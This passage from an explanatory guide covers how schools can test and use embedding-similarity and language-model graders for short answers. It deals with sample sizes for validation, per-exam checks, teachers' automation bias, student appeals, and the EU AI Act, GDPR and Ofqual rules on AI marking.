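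### When similarity still makes sense

A current language model is the better choice for a teacher who has new questions, one reference answer for each, and permission to use an outside service. It handles contradictions and unfamiliar wording better than embedding similarity does, can use a mark scheme, and costs little. Similarity is still competitive when a school or testing board reuses a question with many students and has hundreds of marked answers to it, as the results on medical exams and ASAP-SAS show. It also suits schools that can't send answers elsewhere and have only basic computers.

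Software can also use similarity to mark answers that nearly match a stored one, as ACTA does, and send the rest to a language model. If similarity settles 700 of 1,000 answers, this saves 56 of the 80 cents in the example. More usefully, students who write nearly the same thing get the same mark, results arrive faster, and fewer answers leave the school. This works best for names and terms. In explanations, an added "not" may leave the similarity high enough to count as a match, so the answer would never reach the language model.

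It is safer to run both graders on every answer and have the teacher mark those on which they disagree, because different methods make different mistakes. In the 2023 study by Bexte and colleagues, all five graders correctly labelled the same answer as right or wrong for only 44% of the Beetle and SciEntsBank answers. A majority vote rarely beat the best single grader, so disagreement seems more useful for finding answers to check than for deciding their marks. The study didn't include a language model, so a school would have to check how many errors the two graders share.

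Embeddings have the clearest advantage in grouping similar answers. A language model can mark 434 exam answers with 434 requests, but comparing every answer with every other takes 434 × 433 / 2 = 93,961 comparisons. An encoder processes each answer once, and an ordinary computer then calculates all the cosines in moments. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer make this argument for embeddings in their study of physics exams, in which 252 of the 434 students who sat the exam agreed to take part.

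The groups of answers contained more similar marks than expected by chance, but answers with quite different marks still ended up together. A further test by Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer with artificial solutions suggested that encoders sort physics problems as novices do, more by surface features than by the underlying physics. The groups can still help a teacher, who can mark similar answers faster by reading them one after another and reuse the same comment for a common mistake, as long as each answer gets its own mark.

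## Testing and using the method in a school

Published accuracy figures help a school choose a grader, but they come from other students' answers to other questions. To find out how well a grader marks its own students, a school can take these steps in order:

1. Decide what the marks are for.
2. Have teachers mark a sample of answers by hand, without seeing the software's marks.
3. Set one limit for false passes and another for false fails.
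4. Compare the two sets of marks, and go no further if the software exceeds either limit.
5. Start with practice exercises.
6. Keep checking some automatic marks in every exam.
7. Let students appeal to a teacher.

The comparison should also include altered answers like those described earlier, and separate figures for second-language speakers and other groups.

### What the marks are for

An error rate that is harmless in one use can be unacceptable in another:

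| Use | Who sees the software's mark first | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice | The student | The student keeps a wrong idea or doubts a right one |
| Homework | The student for passes, the teacher for everything else | A few marks, which the teacher can correct |
| Second check on a teacher's marks | The teacher, after marking | A few minutes of rechecking, or a slip that stays in place |
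| Final exam | An examiner, after marking | Possibly a place on a course or a repeated year |

When students practise privately, nobody records the mark, and they can compare their answer with the reference answer straight away. Students rarely question a pass, so the software should show the reference answer after passes as well as fails.

A school can also let students try again. Schneider and colleagues cite a programming course that did this during exams, which lowered the share of right answers that failed. However, extra attempts also let more wrong answers pass. Schneider and colleagues' own grader failed 10% of right answers and passed 18% of wrong ones. If a student's two attempts were independent, those figures would become 1% and 33%, so extra attempts suit practice better than work that counts toward a grade.

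For homework, the software can release passes at once and hold fails until a teacher has read them, so that no student fails because of a score alone. With the thresholds that Schneider and colleagues used, a class of 30 answering ten questions would give the teacher about 114 deferred answers and 39 automatic fails to read, which is about half of the 300 answers.

When a school uses the software to check a teacher's marks, the software only has to flag the ones worth rechecking. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 answers and gets 20 wrong, and the software is right 90% of the time whether or not the teacher is. It flags 18 of the 20 wrong marks and 98 of the 980 correct ones. The teacher then rechecks 116 answers to find 18 mistakes, about one in six. The software will find fewer mistakes if it often makes the same ones as the teacher, for example on answers with unusual wording.

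Schneider and colleagues consider about 90% accuracy too low for fully automatic marking of high-stakes exams, but good enough for trial exams and second checks. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, argues that schools and exam boards need more evidence when the stakes are higher and when the software has more influence on the result. Exam boards in England rarely reuse or pre-test their questions, so they usually have no student answers to test a grader on beforehand.

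Williamson also raises the objection that deferral in exams, where software marks most answers and people mark the rest, in effect holds students in the same exam to slightly different criteria. This matters little when the answer is a date or a named term. When the answer is an explanation, a human might accept loose wording that the software would have failed, but only some students' answers are marked by a human.

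### Marking the sample

The sample should cover several questions of the kind the school plans to automate and include enough of both the software's passes and its fails. Schneider and colleagues' grader failed only 13% of answers. At that rate, a random sample would need about 450 answers to include 59 fails. It is quicker for a colleague to draw 59 passes and 59 fails, mix them and remove the software's marks before the teacher sees them.

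The school should set its error limits before anyone compares the marks, because it is tempting to accept an error rate of 8% after seeing it. With this kind of sample, the limits apply to the share of automatic passes that are wrong answers and the share of automatic fails that are right ones.

Some disagreements will be due to the teacher's mistakes. A teacher who marks 2% of answers wrongly would disagree with perfect software on about three of 149 answers. So a second teacher should settle each disagreement, without knowing which mark came from the software.

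### How many answers to check

If the software gets a share p of its marks wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen marks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A teacher who checks the software's marks on one class's 30 answers to a question and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 9.5%. At the same confidence level, ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 answers without a marking error, ruling out one above 2% takes 149, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

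A small sample is also hard on good software. If the true error rate is 2%, well within a limit of 5%, the chance of getting through 59 answers without an error is only 30%. A larger sample can allow a few errors and still rule out a rate above 5%:

| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Chance that software with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
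| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The school has to choose a row in advance. If it draws a new sample of 59 whenever the last one contained an error, software with an error rate of 5% has a 14% chance of passing within three tries, compared with 5% for a single try.

Like a test for bias, these calculations treat every answer as independent, so it is better to take a few answers from each of many students and questions. Fifty-nine answers to one question can show that the software marks that question well, but they are weak evidence of how well it marks other questions.

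When the sample does contain errors, a range is more informative than a single figure. Twenty errors in 200 answers gives an error rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%.

### Checking each exam with the deferred answers

A grader that passed its test in September may do badly on an exam in March if the topic is new or a different teacher wrote the questions. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend checking the grader on every exam. This requires no extra marking, because the check uses the deferred answers, which a teacher has to mark anyway.

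The software also works out the mark it would have given each deferred answer with a single threshold, which was 0.76 in this part of the study. Suppose 40 deferred answers have similarities above 0.76, so the software would have passed them all. In a large set of earlier answers, 75% of such answers deserved to pass. If the teacher passes 32 of the 40, or 80%, the software is doing at least as well as usual, and the school accepts its automatic passes. If the teacher passes only 22, or 55%, something is wrong with the software, the questions or the teacher's marking. The same comparison for deferred answers below 0.76 tests the automatic fails.

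If the shortfall is small, the teacher can raise the accuracy required of automatic marks by the same amount. With a shortfall of five points, for example, the teacher would raise a 90% minimum to 95%, and the software would defer more answers.

The check assumes that if the software does worse than usual on the doubtful answers it defers, it also does worse on the ones it marks itself. Schneider and colleagues found only a weak correlation between its accuracy on the two groups. Accuracy often differed from the expected level by a few percentage points, and the check couldn't reliably detect this. When they accepted the software only if it did at least as well as usual on the deferred answers, they rejected it half the time. When they did accept it, its automatic marks still had a 50% risk of missing the accuracy target.

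Schneider and colleagues simulated a sharp drop in the software's accuracy by turning 20% of its correct marks into errors. They estimate that the check would miss such a failure at most 0.6% of the time, and less than 0.01% of the time with the strict settings they propose for exams. Under those settings the software marks only about 10% of the answers, so even if it got every one wrong, the overall error rate would rise by about ten percentage points.

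That simulation was favorable to the method because it added errors to both deferred and automatic marks. Similarity can fail in a way that affects only the automatic marks. For example, if students add "not" to an otherwise correct sentence, their answers may score 0.95 and pass, while the software remains just as accurate on answers between the two thresholds.

Real exams are also smaller than the simulated ones. Each simulated exam was a random 5% of the test data, which would be roughly 2,000 answers if the test questions had the usual number of answers. A class of 30 would have to answer about 70 questions to produce as many. If the class answers ten questions, the teacher marks about 114 deferred answers. The software would normally be right on about 77% of these, but chance alone could move that figure between 69% and 85%. A fall of 20 points would still be noticeable. On a single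 question with 11 deferred answers, chance could move the figure between about 52% and 100%, so the same fall could easily go unnoticed.

A school should therefore have the teacher check a small random sample of automatic marks in each exam, along with the deferred answers. Thirty marks from one exam are too few to show much, but after five exams the teacher has checked 150. If none was wrong, the average error rate of automatic marks over those exams is probably below 2%.

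### Do teachers correct a suggested mark?

Many plans for automatic marking rely on a teacher to check the software's marks. People tend to trust automated suggestions too much, which psychologists call automation bias. According to *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, earlier research found that automated aids can make people check less for themselves.

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how 1,339 teachers in Greece marked a student's exercise after seeing a wrong suggested mark. Each teacher saw five answers, a list showing which were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was right. The survey randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own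 marks.

When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI's. These averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, but the published estimate of the label's effect, which comes from a regression, is 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers who deferred most to the AI were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, and a school might well choose such teachers to run its grading software.

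Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to the perceived ability and responsibility of the AI system. But they also found that teachers rated the supposed AI lower than the supposed colleague, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The explanation is therefore less certain than the effect.

The AI label may not be the main problem. Even when the harsh suggested mark came from a colleague, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark, although the survey had told them which answers were right. Copying the suggestion would have given an error of 3 points. Every group saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.39-point gap the suggestion caused, and some teachers may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points. Teachers may also be more careful with their own students than in a survey. Still, the result suggests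 that a quick review would leave many false fails uncorrected.

Vittorini and colleagues tested BERT embeddings in a data science class and reported that the teacher marked faster when able to use the software's results. Schneider and colleagues point out that Vittorini's team didn't check whether the marks were correct. The teacher may have saved time by accepting the software's errors.

Williamson compares several ways to combine human and automatic marking. If a person reviews every automatic mark, the exam board saves no work and the software's mark may influence the reviewer. If the software and the person mark separately and a reviewer looks at the differences, the software can't influence the first human mark. For deferred answers, a school can keep the teacher's mark independent by hiding the similarity and the software's provisional mark. The exam-by-exam check also requires hiding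 them, because a teacher who follows the software's suggestions will make the software look accurate.

### Appeals

Students can appeal only if they know that software marked their work. They should be able to see their answer, the reference answer and the mark. The teacher who decides the appeal should re-mark the answer without seeing its similarity score.

Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which a grader with 90% accuracy marked college students' programming answers. The students overestimated how often it marked correct answers wrong. Publishing the measured rate of this error would help students decide whether to appeal.

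The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how often the method fails correct answers. If only one in five wrongly failed students appeals, ten successful appeals mean about fifty false fails. When an appeal succeeds because the student used a valid wording that the reference didn't cover, the teacher should add that wording as a reference and re-mark everyone's answers to the question, so that students who didn't appeal benefit too.

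Universities in England and Wales have another reason to keep a person in charge of marking. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints, can't overrule academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection depends on an expert having formed a view of the work. If staff only sign off suggested marks, a student can complain that no expert did so, and the university may find that complaint difficult to answer.

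### The rules in December 2026

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. A similarity grader used for school marks would very probably count as high-risk, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not all educational software does.

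The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. From then on, suppliers will have to manage risks, document accuracy and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Schools will have to assign competent staff to that oversight and tell students when a system helps to make decisions about them. The Act specifically says that these staff should be aware of automation bias.

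The 2024 text exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. Its preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher's finished marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern. A similarity grader used only as a second check might therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules, but the supplier has to document why.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An exam that decides who repeats a year probably has such effects, but a practice exercise is very unlikely to. Exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision or the person explicitly consents, come with safeguards. A teacher's signature may not avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about credit scores that producing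 a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, is stricter. Ofqual (2024) states that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, partly because they require human judgement and partly because of the risk of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks. AI may still support human marking and check its quality. Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026 and said that its regulatory approach "remains the same", in a notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

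The rule against using AI as the sole marker covers regulated qualifications, not everyday homework, but it can still apply in schools. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* applies it to assessments that a school or college marks itself. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* allows AI assistance with such work but holds the human assessor fully accountable for the marks.

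In Texas, software scores written answers in the state tests unless its confidence is low. An exam board in England couldn't do this under Ofqual's current policy, because software alone would decide many students' marks.

### What schools do now, and what teachers object to

Most teachers who use AI seem to use it for work other than grading. The Education Review Office's *Most NZ principals, teachers, students using AI* (2026) reports that more than four in five teachers in New Zealand use AI, and it mentions planning, preparation and tailoring lessons to students. About three quarters of schools had no strategic approach to AI. A school without one would have trouble with even the first step above, deciding what the marks are for.

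Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a marking tool that geography teachers can use and some schools are testing in English, history and social studies. Unlike a similarity grader, it comments on essays and longer answers, but the way it divides work with teachers is relevant. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that teachers review, edit or reject each suggestion before students see it. One English teacher first gave the tool three to five scripts that he had marked in detail. His students then completed six drafts in three weeks, which he said would have taken most of a term with marking by hand. He leaves Markly's grades switched off and gives the final grade himself, so that no suggested mark can influence him.

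Northern Ireland's draft AI strategy proposes that AI help teachers with grading. Slugger O'Toole's *AI in NI schools* (2026) objects that the Education Authority relied on one supplier-funded study when it announced its rollout of AI assistants. The study recorded what participants believed and didn't measure what pupils learned.

Supporters of automatic marking reply that human marking has its own faults, such as fatigue and drifting standards. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and sent uncertain cases to human markers. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, doesn't say how often two human markers agreed on the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether 91% is good.

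Some teachers object for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Union members at the University of Auckland are asking for a say in the design of AI systems and for protection of jobs, privacy and students' learning. In the Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026), a lecturer says that students feel they aren't getting value for money if AI designs and marks their courses. A test on 149 answers can't resolve that complaint, but using the software only for practice and second checks would partly address it, because a teacher would still read and mark the work that counts towards a grade.
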